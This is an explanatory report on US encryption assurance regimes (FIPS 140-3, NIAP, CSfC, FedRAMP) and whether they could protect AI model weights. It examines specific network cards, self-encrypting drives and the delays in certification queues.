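# Government assurance regimes for encrypting high-value data in transit and at rest

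## What do government encryption regimes assure, and whom do they bind?

Many governments run official programmes to check that the encryption they buy for sensitive data works. In the United States, most of this work is done by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the civilian side of government, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for military, intelligence and classified systems. One of their programmes covers the mathematical algorithm, another the chip or software library that runs it, and others whole products and networks. A vendor who advertises "government-grade encryption" may have passed all of these checks or only the easiest one.

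The companies that build the largest AI models have a reason to care about government encryption rules. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies it gets most of what the company paid for. Whether the rules that protect state secrets could also protect weights depends first on what those rules are and who has to follow them.

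### Encryption in brief

Data in transit moves over a link or network, where an eavesdropper can copy it. Data at rest sits on storage media, which a thief can take. Data in use is being processed, and encrypting links and drives does not protect it then, because a processor ordinarily has to hold data unencrypted while it computes.

Most encryption of data in transit and at rest is symmetric, meaning that the two ends share one secret key that both scrambles and unscrambles the data. The usual algorithm is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES-256 uses a 256-bit key, and searching the 2^256 possible keys is beyond any computer anyone knows how to build.

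AES requires both machines to hold the same key but does not give them a way to agree on one. Key establishment lets two parties with no prior contact agree on a secret key over an open channel. Digital signatures protect against impersonation. The signer uses a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A typical secure connection uses signatures to prove who is at each end, then establishes a key, then encrypts the data with AES.

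For decades, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography have been used for key establishment and signatures, but a large enough quantum computer would break both. Larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys would not fix this, according to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), whereas symmetric algorithms remain secure if their keys are long enough. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. NIST's replacements are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. With ML-KEM, one party sends a public key, the other uses it to wrap a fresh secret, and only the holder of the matching private key can unwrap it.

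Four technologies use these pieces. IPsec encrypts internet packets between gateways or hosts, and its companion protocol, IKEv2, establishes the keys. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames on a single link, and its key protocol is MKA. TLS, which web browsers use, encrypts a connection between two programs. A self-encrypting drive's controller encrypts everything written to the drive.

### Where a model's weights travel

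During training, the weights are held in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split it across many, which constantly exchange data over the fabric, the high-speed network that joins them. Each server connects to the fabric through network cards such as the ConnectX-7, which runs at 400 gigabits per second. NVIDIA (2025) lists RoCE and GPUDirect Storage among the card's features. RoCE lets one machine write directly into another's memory over Ethernet, and GPUDirect Storage moves data between storage and accelerator memory without routing it through the server's main memory.

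The training software periodically saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights and often the training state) to a storage system. The company may then send that checkpoint over fibre that leaves the building to a second site, for backup or to serve customers.

A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 400 Gb/s card moves at most 50 gigabytes a second, so the model could pass through one card in 40 seconds. An encryptor running at a tenth of that speed would take almost seven minutes. That might be tolerable for an occasional backup, but the same slowdown would cripple the fabric, where accelerators sit idle until the data arrives.

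Encryption can cover most of this route, but it leaves some points where the data is unencrypted. MACsec or IPsec suits the fabric and the fibre between sites, TLS suits connections between storage software and its clients, and self-encrypting drives suit the stored checkpoint. However, MACsec normally protects one link at a time, so a switch decrypts each frame and encrypts it again for the next link. Once unlocked, a self-encrypting drive returns unencrypted data to any software that has access to it. The weights are also ordinarily unencrypted in accelerator memory.

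### Five layers of assurance

NSA wants to avoid needless complexity because, it says, more security products fail through implementation or configuration errors than through weak algorithms. That is also a reason to check much more than the algorithm. The American regimes fall into five layers, each covering more of the system than the one before.

| Layer | Main US regime | Who runs it | Evidence it produces | Who must comply |
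|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | NIST's algorithm standards; CNSA 2.0 for National Security Systems | NIST; NSA | A record that an implementation passed NIST's algorithm tests | Federal agencies; owners of National Security Systems |
| Module | FIPS 140-3 | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | A numbered certificate for a specific version of a module | Federal agencies, and contractors running modules for them |
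| Product | NIAP evaluation | NSA, through commercial laboratories | An evaluation report and a place on the Product Compliant List | Agencies buying commercial products for National Security Systems |
| Layered solution | Commercial Solutions for Classified, or a Type 1 encryptor instead | NSA | Registration of an installation, or NSA certification of the Type 1 device | Agencies protecting classified data |
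| Authorised system | Risk Management Framework; FedRAMP for cloud services | The agency's authorising official, with FedRAMP's programme office for cloud | An authorisation to operate | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them |

NIST publishes the cryptographic algorithm standards, and NSA picks a narrower set from them. That set, CNSA 2.0, requires AES with 256-bit keys, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 (the largest version of each) at every level of classification. NIST's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program tests whether an implementation computes the algorithm correctly. A device can pass this test and still generate predictable keys or leave them where an intruder can read them.

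The module layer addresses such failures. A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware within a defined boundary that performs encryption and holds keys. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), better known as FIPS 140-3, sets requirements in areas such as physical security, authentication, self-tests and key handling, at four increasing levels of security. An accredited independent laboratory tests the module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's submission before issuing a certificate. More than 1,000 modules hold active validations, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page. Under a rule on the same page, federal agencies must treat data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plaintext.

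FIPS 140-3 validation applies to a cryptographic module, not to the whole product that contains it. Vendors may label such a product "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but NIST warns that the validation gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. Some products are instead described as "compliant", which means only that the vendor believes the product meets the standard. Anyone can check that a module is validated by looking up its certificate number.

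The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NSA runs under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, is responsible for evaluating whole products. The US Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) describes the process. The vendor hires one of nine approved laboratories, which tests the product against a Protection Profile, a published set of security requirements for one class of product, and searches for known vulnerabilities. NIAP reviews the laboratory's report and, if satisfied, adds the product to its Product Compliant List. The vendor and the laboratory choose which features to test, so a device that is both a network switch and a VPN gateway can be listed with one of those functions untested.

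For classified data, a listed product is only one component of the required protection. Under Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), an agency combines commercial products into two independent layers of encryption, following an NSA design document called a capability package. Separate packages cover mobile devices, campus wireless networks, links between sites and data at rest. The agency must register each installation. NSA accepts the risk inherent in the published design, while the agency's own authorising official is responsible for whether the installation matches it. The older alternative is a Type 1 encryptor, a government-controlled device that NSA certifies to protect classified data with a single layer. NSA policy is to consider CSfC first, but Type 1 devices remain in use where commercial products cannot meet the need.

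In the last layer, an authorising official reviews the complete system, including its users, buildings, procedures and encryption, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The official works through NIST's catalogue of security controls. For a National Security System, the cryptographic controls must use the "NSA Approved" option, which means that CNSA 2.0 and NSA's guidance on product validation apply. Cloud services sold to civilian agencies go through FedRAMP, a shared version of this process.

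Each layer of assurance relies on evidence from the one below. NSA will not put a product on the CSfC list until NIAP has listed it, and the rules for National Security Systems typically call for a validated module inside the product. A missing certificate at a lower layer can therefore delay every approval that depends on it.

### Who has to comply

Civilian federal agencies must use validated modules whenever they decide that information needs cryptographic protection. The Federal Register notice announcing FIPS 140-3 (2019) describes the standard's scope as commercial cryptography for information outside national security. Executive Order 14412, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), directs agencies to move their high-value and high-impact systems to quantum-resistant algorithms and leaves National Security Systems to a separate track.

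National Security Systems include more than classified computers. The definition that the DoD Office of Inspector General reproduces covers systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons, other systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and any system that holds classified information. The mission-critical category excludes payroll and similar routine administrative systems. Three policies from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems bind the owners of National Security Systems: Policy 15 on algorithms, Policy 11 on commercial products and Policy 7 on CSfC.

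Contractors come under these rules when they act for the government. FIPS 140-3 covers modules that contractors operate for an agency, and the definition of a National Security System includes systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. The rules for contractors' own internal systems are changing. In June 2026 the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, proposed to extend a NIST security standard, SP 800-171, to every federal contractor that handles Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), according to the law firm Skadden's *Big Changes Coming for Government Contractors* (2026). Until now the requirement has applied mainly to defence contractors. The proposal could reach contracts for ordinary commercial services and exempts only off-the-shelf items, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

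Executive Order 14412 adds a second proposal, giving the same council until 19 December 2026 to publish a draft rule that would require "covered contractors" to meet NIST's cryptographic standards by the end of 2030. The order does not define a covered contractor, so whom the rule binds will depend largely on the council's definition.

These regimes do not bind private firms that do not work for the government. NSA states that it does not use CNSA 2.0 to dictate algorithms outside National Security Systems, though it expects others to adopt them for compatibility. FIPS 140-3 also imposes no general duty on businesses.

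An AI lab that trains its own model with its own money is in this last group. Its cluster does not run on behalf of an agency, so it is neither a federal system nor a National Security System. Its weights are not CUI, because that label applies only to information that the government creates or owns, or that someone creates or holds for it. If the lab sells to the government, the requirements apply only to what the contract covers. The lab could run an authorised service for an agency on one set of machines and train its next model on another set without any certificate. It could even use validated encryption for the agency's copy of a model's weights and choose its own protection for a copy of the same weights in the training cluster.

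### One network card, five layers

The ConnectX-7 shows what the full set of checks would involve. NVIDIA says the card's hardware encrypts and decrypts IPsec, MACsec and TLS traffic as it passes, but buyers have to order the right version. Its manual lists two 400 Gb/s cards whose part numbers differ by one letter, MCX75310AAC-NEAT with cryptography and MCX75310AAS-NEAT without. NVIDIA's firmware notes mark the second "Crypto Disabled", and the company gives the same description to a board with four ConnectX-7 adapters that run at up to 400 Gb/s each.

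To carry classified data through the version with cryptography, an agency would first need algorithm test results for the card's AES engine and for the ML-KEM and ML-DSA code that agrees the keys, which would probably run in software on the server. It would then need a FIPS 140-3 certificate that covers the card's exact hardware and firmware. NVIDIA has one for an accelerator. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, published by Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the validation, reports that it is Level 2, under certificate 5446. That certificate does not cover the network card in the same server, and no counterpart appears to have been published for the ConnectX-7.

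At the product layer, the agency would look for a NIAP evaluation that tested the MACsec or IPsec function of the card, or more likely of a server or gateway containing it. The card would also need an entry in NSA's *CSfC Components List* to be used in a CSfC installation. In mid-2026 the list's MACsec section included switches, routers and radios from companies such as Cisco and Aruba, but no server network cards. An entry would qualify the card for one of the two encryption layers, and the agency would have to find an independent product for the other. The agency would then register the design with NSA and ask its own authorising official to accept the whole system.

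A private lab training its own model does not need any of these approvals. No regime in the table forbids it from filling a cluster with the card that has its cryptography disabled.

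## What does a FIPS 140-3 certificate prove about a network card or drive?

A FIPS 140-3 certificate proves only that one version of a cryptographic module passed its tests. How much a buyer of a network card or drive can learn from it depends mostly on where the vendor drew the module's boundary. AMD drew it around a single firmware file in a data-centre network card, and the code in that file cannot encrypt traffic. Samsung drew it around a complete NVMe drive, a fast type of solid-state drive common in AI servers.

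### What the laboratory tests

The vendor defines the boundary and writes a security policy, a public document that describes the module, its versions and the conditions for using it. FIPS 140-3 contains few detailed requirements of its own. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, it refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, and laboratories test against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759.

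A module's functions are called "services", and the policy must list which roles may use each one. A crypto officer sets up and manages the module, while an ordinary user encrypts and decrypts data. A module is in its approved mode of operation when it uses only NIST-approved algorithms in approved ways. Many modules can also run outside that mode, where the validation gives no assurance. Pensando Systems' *Pensando Crypto Engine* (2022), the policy for an encryption engine on a network card, lists many functions outside the approved mode, including RSA signatures and random number generation.

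The laboratory checks how the module generates and erases each key, where it stores the key, and whether the key can leave the module. It also checks the module's self-tests. When the module powers on, it must verify that nobody has altered its firmware. Before using an algorithm, it runs a known-answer test, a sample calculation whose correct result it already holds. If a test fails, the module must stop outputting data.

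The four security levels differ most in physical protection and in how operators prove who they are.

| Level | Physical protection | Operator authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | By role, for example one password for all crypto officers |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of keys if someone opens a cover | By individual identity |
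| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | By individual identity, with more than one factor |

A module's overall level is the lowest level it achieves in any applicable area. Vendors can mark some areas "not applicable", as AMD and Samsung both do for non-invasive security, which concerns attacks that recover keys from a device's power use or radio emissions. The overall level does not measure the strength of the encryption, since a Level 1 software library and a Level 4 device can both run AES-256.

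### Why correct arithmetic is not enough

In NIST's algorithm testing programme (CAVP), the laboratory feeds set inputs to an implementation and compares its outputs with the correct ones. The separate Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) then assesses the module as a whole. Samsung lists four CAVP numbers for its drive but notes that the drive does not use every algorithm they cover. A CAVP number alone is therefore weak evidence about a product.

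Algorithm testing can miss flaws in how a device uses AES-GCM, the usual way to encrypt fast network traffic. AES-GCM combines the key with an initialisation value (IV) to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which it mixes with the data. If the sender uses the same IV twice with the same key, it produces the same stream twice. An eavesdropper can then combine the two encrypted packets to cancel out the stream and, by guessing one packet's contents, read the other. The repetition also exposes a value that lets an attacker forge packets. A device that repeats IVs can still pass the CAVP's tests because each individual encryption is correct.

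At data-centre speeds, a device can run out of IVs quickly. A 400 Gb/s card sends about 33 million 1,500-byte packets a second. At that rate, a 32-bit packet counter would run out in just over two minutes, and the card would then need a new key to avoid repeating IVs. A 64-bit counter would last for more than 17,000 years.

Pensando's engine builds each IV from a 32-bit name that identifies the sender and a 64-bit counter. Its policy forbids IVs from outside the module and requires new keys whenever the module loses power. Without the new-key rule, a card could restart its counter at zero after a power cut and reuse old IVs with an old key. The CMVP is responsible for checking these conditions because they concern how the module behaves over time.

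### Two policies, line by line

AMD's product, which contains a module called PenTrust, is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors that takes networking, storage and security work off the server. Samsung's product is the PM1743/PM1745 series of self-encrypting drives.

| | AMD PenTrust | Samsung PM1743/PM1745 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One firmware file, running on a small processor inside the DPU | The whole drive, inside two aluminium-alloy cases |
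| Overall level | 1 | 2 |
| Tested version | Firmware 5.0.0 on DPU 08-0010-01 | 16 part numbers, each tied to firmware OPP90D5Q, 3.1.0, 3P00 or 3R00 |
| Approved services | Hash data, verify signatures, decrypt, manage start-up keys, report status | Encrypt and decrypt stored data, lock and unlock, set passwords, erase, update firmware |
| Authentication | None | Password of 8 to 32 bytes |
| Physical security | Not applicable | Two tamper-evident labels |
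| Caveats and conditions | None on the certificate | The operator must check the labels and firmware version, set a new password and activate locking |

### The network card

NIST's *Certificate #4819* (2024) is active until 30 September 2029 and lists AES-GCM among PenTrust's approved algorithms. A buyer who read no further could reasonably conclude that NIST had validated the card's traffic encryption.

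The security policy for PenTrust (AMD, 2023) lists AES only for decryption. PenTrust does not generate keys, agree on them with another machine or support any network protocol. Its main job appears to be guarding the card's start-up, and it holds a public key for verifying the software image that the card's main processors run. This helps because an attacker who replaced the image might be able to copy traffic before the card encrypted it. However, the certificate gives no assurance about the engine that would encrypt a model's weights as they crossed the fabric.

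A certificate's caveat line can also limit what it proves. NIST's *Certificate #4689*, for a TLS library from Pensando, carries the caveat "No assurance of the minimum strength of generated keys". This usually means the module takes its randomness from outside its boundary, so NIST cannot vouch for how predictable its keys are. PenTrust's certificate has no such caveat, but PenTrust also generates no keys.

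Pensando's traffic engine had a certificate under the older FIPS 140-2. The certificate covered the AES-GCM hardware on the DSC2-2Q200 card and expired on 21 September 2026, according to the *Pensando Crypto Engine* page on sec-certs, a site that indexes security certificates. AMD does not appear to have a FIPS 140-3 replacement.

AMD lists "Pensando DPU 2.0 platforms" in the "FIPS-certified portfolio" on its website, but adds that the certifications are tied to technologies such as PenTrust. PenTrust, a component of the DPU, is the validated module, so a seller who called the card's IPsec encryption "FIPS compliant" would have no certificate to support the claim.

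NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 has no FIPS 140-3 certificate, and the company's other ConnectX cards and its BlueField DPUs appear to have none either. NVIDIA's brief for the older ConnectX-6 Dx advertises a "one-time-FIPS-certification approach", which presumably means that customers could rely on one certified card instead of certifying each drive behind it. This is a marketing claim, and it doesn't show that the card is certified unless someone can match it to a certificate number.

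There is also no public sign that an NVIDIA certificate is pending. NIST (2026) lists modules whose test reports it has received, and the list of 30 November includes nothing from NVIDIA, although NIST withholds nine of the 181 entries. It shows Microsoft's DPU encryption library as under review and two versions of Intel's Inline Crypto Engine as waiting for resubmission. A second list, from NIST (2026), covers modules still at the laboratory and also includes nothing from NVIDIA, with one entry withheld. NIST describes this second list as a "marketing service" for vendors and has no detailed information about the modules on it, so an entry shows little more than that the vendor has a contract with a laboratory.

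Amazon may have the same gap as AMD, judging by its module names. The Nitro Card Security Engine reached the final stage of review in June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The separate Nitro Networking Cryptographic Module, which sounds much more like the part that encrypts traffic, was still at the laboratory in late November.

### The drive

Samsung's validation covers much more of what a buyer would care about, because the boundary includes the encryption engine, the random number generator and the stored keys. The drive derives one key from the operator's password and uses it to unwrap a second key. The second key unwraps a third, which encrypts the data with AES-256. The operator can erase the drive almost instantly by having it replace the third key, which leaves the old data unreadable.

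Like other self-encrypting drives, the drive protects data only while it is locked. After an operator unlocks a range of storage, reads and writes to that range need no further authentication until someone locks it again or the drive loses power. FIPS 140-3 permits this design, which protects against a thief who pulls the drive from a rack but not against an intruder who controls the running server.

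Even against a thief, the drive's protection depends heavily on the password. Samsung puts the chance of guessing it in one attempt at no more than 1 in 2^64, which is true only if the password's bytes are random. An attacker can try at most 80 passwords a minute through the connector, but one who could read the flash chips directly might avoid that limit and test guesses on faster computers. The usual defence is to slow each guess by repeating the password calculation many times. Samsung's drive repeats it 281 times, to keep response times acceptable, whereas NIST's guidance on password-derived keys recommends at least 1,000. A long random password removes the problem, but the operator has to choose one.

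The physical protection is similarly modest. Anyone with a screwdriver can open the case, and the labels only show afterwards that someone has opened it. Samsung asks operators to inspect the labels "as often as feasible", which is a lot of work in a data centre with thousands of drives. By default, anyone who can send commands to the drive can erase it without a password. This could destroy a company's only copy of a checkpoint, though it would not expose the data.

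The validation applies only to the listed combinations of hardware and firmware, so a buyer has to check the part number and firmware version against the certificate. The product name alone doesn't identify the validated configuration. Samsung's *SSD FIPS 140-3 Security Policy* for another PM1743 configuration claims only Level 1, and NIST began reviewing a further PM1743 submission in November 2026. If Samsung fixes a bug and the operator installs the new version, the drive is no longer covered until the new firmware is validated.

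### Certified modules that broke anyway

Critics of validation point to certified products that turned out to be badly insecure. One of the best-known cases is ROCA, a flaw in a code library for Infineon's security chips. An RSA key depends on two large secret primes. To save time, Infineon's library generated them with a formula that left far fewer possibilities than there should have been. Anyone with the public key could recognise the pattern and, at common key lengths, work out the private key. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) described the flaw and estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. The flawed library was in products with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 750,000 national identity cards.

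Infineon's weak keys encrypted and signed correctly, so testing their outputs could not reveal the flaw, known as ROCA. Someone had to examine how the library chose its primes to find it. Validation covers key generation, so ROCA is evidence of a weakness in the validation process.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 with NSA's backing, was a different kind of failure. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. In 2007 Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number relating them. With that number and about 32 bytes of the generator's output, an eavesdropper could predict all its later output, including keys. Press reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, indicated that NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator and later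 withdrew it.

Until then, vendors could get the generator validated. The laboratory would confirm that a module implemented it correctly, but any correct implementation included the back door. Stricter testing would not have helped, because the fault was in the standard. Buyers of validated products trust NIST's choice of algorithms as well as the laboratory's work.

Defenders of the programme reply that validation was never meant to be a full search for vulnerabilities, and FIPS 140-3 itself states that conformance is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a certificate as proof that nobody can break a product, but it is less convincing when a module fails at something the laboratory did test. In December 2013, Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation disclosed that a bug in OpenSSL's validated module stopped its Dual_EC_DRBG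 code from working at all in real use. The code had passed both algorithm testing and validation, and nobody had noticed the bug, apparently because nobody used the code.

Still, in a NIST survey from the programme's early years, laboratories found security flaws in about half of the 164 modules they examined, and vendors had to fix them before getting a certificate. The figures are more than twenty years old, and today's vendors may well submit better modules, but the survey does suggest that an unvalidated encryption engine is more likely to contain a basic mistake than a validated one. That is a reason for concern about the many network cards whose traffic engines have no certificate.

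## Why do certificates lag behind the hardware, and by how much?

By the time data-centre hardware gets its FIPS 140-3 certificate, its maker has often announced the next generation. Several modules that finished the process in 2026 had spent about a year in government review. The laboratory stage before that review can take even longer.

### From laboratory contract to certificate

The process starts when a vendor signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and hands over the module and its documents. The module is then an "implementation under test", and how long this stage takes depends on the vendor and the laboratory. When a test fails, the vendor has to fix the module and send it back. The laboratory also needs separate validations of the module's algorithms and its source of randomness before it can submit a report.

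The rules can change while a module is being tested. In September 2025, for example, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* added guidance on key encapsulation mechanisms, the family that includes ML-KEM. A test report must meet the requirements in force on the day the laboratory submits it, so new guidance can mean more work before submission.

After submission, the module passes through the stages that NIST's *Modules In Process* defines. The counts below come from NIST's lists dated 28 and 30 November 2026 and leave out ten modules whose names NIST withholds.

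| Stage | Who has to act | Usual cause of delay | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation under test | Vendor and laboratory | Failed tests, missing documents | 225 |
| Cost recovery | Laboratory and NIST's billing office | Unpaid fee | 3 |
| Pending resubmission | Laboratory | Problems that reviewers found in a quick first check | 13 |
| Pending review | CMVP | No reviewer free | 13 |
| Review | CMVP | Reviewers' workload | 69 |
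| Comment resolution (lab) | Laboratory and vendor | Further tests or documents | 52 |
| Comment resolution (CMVP) | CMVP | Checking the laboratory's answers | 19 |
| Finalisation | CMVP and laboratory | Last corrections | 3 |

Until recently, modules spent most of the certification process waiting for a reviewer. According to sec-certs, an Intel module that appears to belong to a network card waited for 250 of the 341 days it took to reach finalisation in May 2026, and Amazon's Nitro Card Security Engine waited for 329 of 377 days.

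The review itself can also be slow. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reported that the company's module had entered review on 4 December. By February, its laboratory had heard nothing from the reviewers and considered this normal.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) gives the laboratory 90 days to answer reviewers' comments before the CMVP puts the module on hold, and 180 days before the CMVP drops it from the queue. A laboratory can ask for more time. The laboratory testing Cisco's 8800 routers without MACsec may have done so, since the routers had been waiting on it for 305 days as of 30 November. The CMVP may also drop a module that has not finished within two years of entering review.

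Google's encryption module for NVMe storage is an extreme case. Records from sec-certs show it in the older FIPS 140-2 process for at least 1,177 days from June 2021, including 721 days in finalisation, which was the last stage for the Intel module. The *FIPS 140 IUT entry* from sec-certs also shows a Google module of the same name under test for FIPS 140-3 from 30 November 2023. Three years later, NIST's list still showed a Google module of that name at the laboratory. The reason for the delay is not public.

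### How long is the queue now?

Two averages from early 2024 still circulate, although the backlog they describe has since shrunk. The consultancy Keypair reported 579 days from submission to an active certificate. The vendor SafeLogic reported 542 days for the CMVP's part of the queue alone, compared with 367 days under FIPS 140-2. People often confuse the two figures, including Ivezic (2026) in *The 2027 Procurement Gate*, who issued a correction in October.

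In September 2025 the CMVP had 236 modules in process and about 15 people working on them, according to a talk by Lawlor (2025) of the testing laboratory Lightship Security. atsec's *Embracing ACMVP at a Crossroads* reports that NIST had recently lost staff, including key leaders. A government shutdown then sent home the staff who handled fees, although the reviewers kept working. The CMVP planned to review some modules, such as Level 1 software, more narrowly and to clear its queue by mid-2026.

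It came close. The list was down to 205 modules in mid-August 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, and to 181 by 30 November. Only 13 of the publicly named modules were waiting for a reviewer, and nine of those had reached that stage since late October. The other four were SK hynix drives that had been waiting since 2025.

Recent cases also suggest a shorter wait. OpenSSL, an encryption library, submitted its module in October 2025, and Ivezic thought a certificate unlikely before January 2027. It got one in November 2026, after about 13 months. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year, according to Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. By 18 November the CMVP was checking the laboratory's answers to its comments. Nobody appears to have published a new average, so these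 cases are the best guide available.

Much of the equipment that could encrypt an AI company's traffic and storage is still in the certification process. The dates below show when each module entered its current stage, so it may have been in the process for longer.

| Module | Stage | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft DPU encryption library | Review | 28 October 2026 |
| Intel NVMe storage encryption (two entries) | Pending resubmission | 27 May and 5 June 2026 |
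| Cisco 8800 routers with MACsec | Comment resolution (lab) | 24 November 2026 |
| Juniper MX10004 and MX10008 routers with MACsec and IPsec | Pending resubmission | 18 November 2026 |
| Ciena WaveLogic 5 Extreme, an encrypting modem for fibre links | Pending review | 19 November 2026 |
| SK hynix PS1010 and PS1030 drives | Pending review | 25 November 2025 |
| Solidigm P5336 drive | Comment resolution (lab) | 26 November 2026 |
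| AWS Nitro Networking Cryptographic Module | Under test | 17 September 2025 |
| AWS Nitro Ethernet Storage Encryption Engine | Under test | 26 January 2026 |
| Marvell Aquila1 MACsec module | Under test | 3 June 2026 |

### The end of FIPS 140-2

On 21 September 2026 the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates reached the end of their active life, and NIST's policy was to move them all to its historical list. An agency building a new system must now choose a module with an active FIPS 140-3 certificate. For an existing system, an agency that accepts the risk can keep using historical modules and buy more of them. If a module's certificate is revoked, agencies must stop using it.

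The change left buyers with fewer modules to choose from. NIST's figure of more than 1,000 active modules dates from April, when FIPS 140-2 modules still counted. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December, apparently including some that were no longer active. Only 23 of them covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, and none of those 23 was a network card or a drive. Seventeen were software and six were hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys.

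In November, after the deadline, NIST issued six of the eight software certificates that cover ML-DSA, including OpenSSL's. Buyers may have to wait longer to benefit. Hurst points out that a manufacturer may have built its own copy of OpenSSL into a product, in which case the customer can't switch to the validated version until the manufacturer releases a new build.

### One card generation, dated

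NVIDIA's BlueField-3 is a 400 Gb/s DPU from the same generation as the ConnectX-7 network card.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | NVIDIA announces BlueField-3 |
| March 2023 | NVIDIA says that BlueField-3 is in full production |
| November 2023 | NVIDIA's release notes cover firmware 32.38.3056 |
| October 2025 | NVIDIA announces the successor, BlueField-4 |
| November 2026 | BlueField-3 has no apparent FIPS 140-3 certificate and no named entry on either NIST list |

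The firmware version comes from NVIDIA's release notes (2023). There is no sign that NVIDIA ever submitted BlueField-3, so the CMVP isn't to blame for the missing certificate, though an early submission might not have helped much.

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, which has a certificate, spent at least 14 months at the testing laboratory. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the H100 as under test from 22 February 2024, and the snapshot must date from 22 April 2025 or later because it includes an entry from that day. NVIDIA announced the chip in March 2022, more than three years before it was certified. It announced the next generation, Blackwell, less than a month after the H100's testing began.

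A company that bought only certified hardware would often be a generation behind. If BlueField-3 had gone to a laboratory in March 2023, spent 14 months there and then waited the early-2024 average of 579 days, its certificate would have arrived around December 2025, after NVIDIA had announced BlueField-4. With OpenSSL's 13-month wait, it would have arrived around June 2025. AMD's PenTrust certificate dates from about the start of October 2024, the same month AMD announced a newer generation of DPU, Salina.

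### Why a patch can cost a module its certificate

As with Samsung's drive, a bug fix takes any module outside its certificate until the vendor revalidates it. An agency then has to choose between certified code with a known flaw and repaired code that officially counts as no encryption. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026) strongly recommends patching first and revalidating quickly, but leaves the decision to the agency.

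The management manual offers vendors several ways to revalidate:

- **Vulnerability fix.** If a change only repairs a published vulnerability, the laboratory repeats the tests that the change affects, plus a standard set of regression tests. The CMVP handles these submissions in a separate, faster queue. When it approves the fix, it normally removes the old version from the certificate, so customers who have not patched lose their coverage.
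- **Update.** A vendor can make broader changes if they affect less than 30% of the module in each of several categories. Changing two of ten approved services, for example, counts as 20%. These submissions join the same queue as new modules.
- **Sub-chip port.** A vendor can validate an encryption block inside one chip and later move the unchanged block to another chip with reduced testing. Samsung and KIOXIA both have "sub-chip" modules in process, perhaps for this reason.

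In June 2024 the CMVP also introduced interim validation for modules submitted before 2024. An interim certificate lasts two years instead of five. The review was less rigorous and so gave less assurance, according to the testing laboratory atsec's *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024). Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* warned that agencies might not accept the certificates. NIST credits the scheme with greatly speeding up its work, whereas Lawlor saw no significant improvement. The early-2024 averages predate the scheme, so they can't show whether it sped up validation.

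In the longer term, NIST plans to reduce the lag by automating validation, which it described as heavily manual (NIST, 2025). The planned tools would let organisations test their own products and send the results directly to NIST. In the executive summary of a draft guide released in April 2026, NIST acknowledges that software products now change every few weeks or months, much faster than anyone can validate them by hand (NIST, 2026). Automation will probably help software more than network cards and drives, because somebody still has to test seals and enclosures on a physical device.

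### Does the delay make systems less secure?

Critics say that validation encourages vendors to leave old code alone. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, also by Hurst, found that 324 of 415 validated modules (78%) had no recorded update since their first validation. Peter Hesse, a reader, argued in a comment on the article that doing nothing is cheaper for vendors, because a vendor that fixes a bug has to pay for a new validation and may wait a year or more for it. Hurst adds that leaving old code unchanged is becoming riskier as AI tools get better at finding flaws in it.

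The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because some vendors may have shipped patches without revalidating them, others may have obtained a new certificate for the patched version, and some recently validated modules may not have needed a fix yet. Hesse also overlooks the faster route for published vulnerabilities, although that route doesn't cover every bug.

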